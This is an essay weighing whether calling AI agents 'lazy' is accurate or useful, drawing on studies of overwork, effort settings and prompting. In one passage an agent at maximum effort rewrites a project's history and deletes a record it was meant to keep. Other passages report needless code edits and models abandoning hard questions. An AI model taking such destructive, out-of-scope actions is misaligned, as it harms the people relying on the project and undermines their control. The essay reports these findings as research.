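Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an agent that spent several minutes rereading a familiar website project before changing two lines. They measure this kind of waste as

redundancy = (actual cost − lowest sufficient cost) / lowest sufficient cost

A score of 4 means that the agent used five times what the task needed. In the main experiment, a cautious agent scored 22.1 on the simplest edits and 5.4 on the hardest. But this agent was a simulation programmed to read every file, so its scores don't measure how real agents behave. When GPT-4o was told to read everything first, it opened only one to four of the ten files. It used 18% fewer tokens when told to estimate the size of the job first than when told to read everything, but only 4% fewer than with an ordinary prompt. Each figure comes from three runs of five tasks.

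The stronger evidence of overwork comes from the newer models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, which spent far more at high effort on tasks they could already solve. Turning reasoning off did not prevent overwork. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls on tasks it solved at every setting, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. Extra work can also do damage. When GLM-5.2 was asked to clean up a software project, the run at maximum effort did more checking but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to keep, while the run at a lower setting passed.

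Laziness alone would not predict that the same kind of agent leaves long jobs unfinished and also edits code that needs no editing, although people overwork easy jobs too, and someone can be lazy about one thing and fussy about another.

### Is "lazy" still a useful word?

Calling a chatbot lazy is defensible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as lazy will check the end of a long list, ask again for missing parts and tell it plainly to be thorough. These are good habits, and Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that asking for more effort often works. People can also use the word without knowing how a company trained its model, which users rarely know.

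The word "lazy" is less useful for predicting what a model will do when people apply it to every short answer. Ma and Liu counted an answer as lazy if it left out something the prompt required, and by that standard every condition they tested was lazy. Readers can't tell from that label whether a model was saving tokens, failed to retain the instruction, or couldn't do the work.

The more serious objection to calling a model lazy is that it points to the wrong remedy. With a lazy employee, a manager might offer a bonus, watch more closely or insist on more checking. Promising a reward had little effect on the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested. GPT-5.4 mini made more needless edits when it was required to reproduce each bug before fixing it, whereas telling it that it could report the bug as gone prevented most of them. If a model has learned from a length penalty to give up on hard questions,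 a developer has to change the penalty. If a bug has deleted an agent's earlier reasoning, telling the agent to try harder won't restore it.
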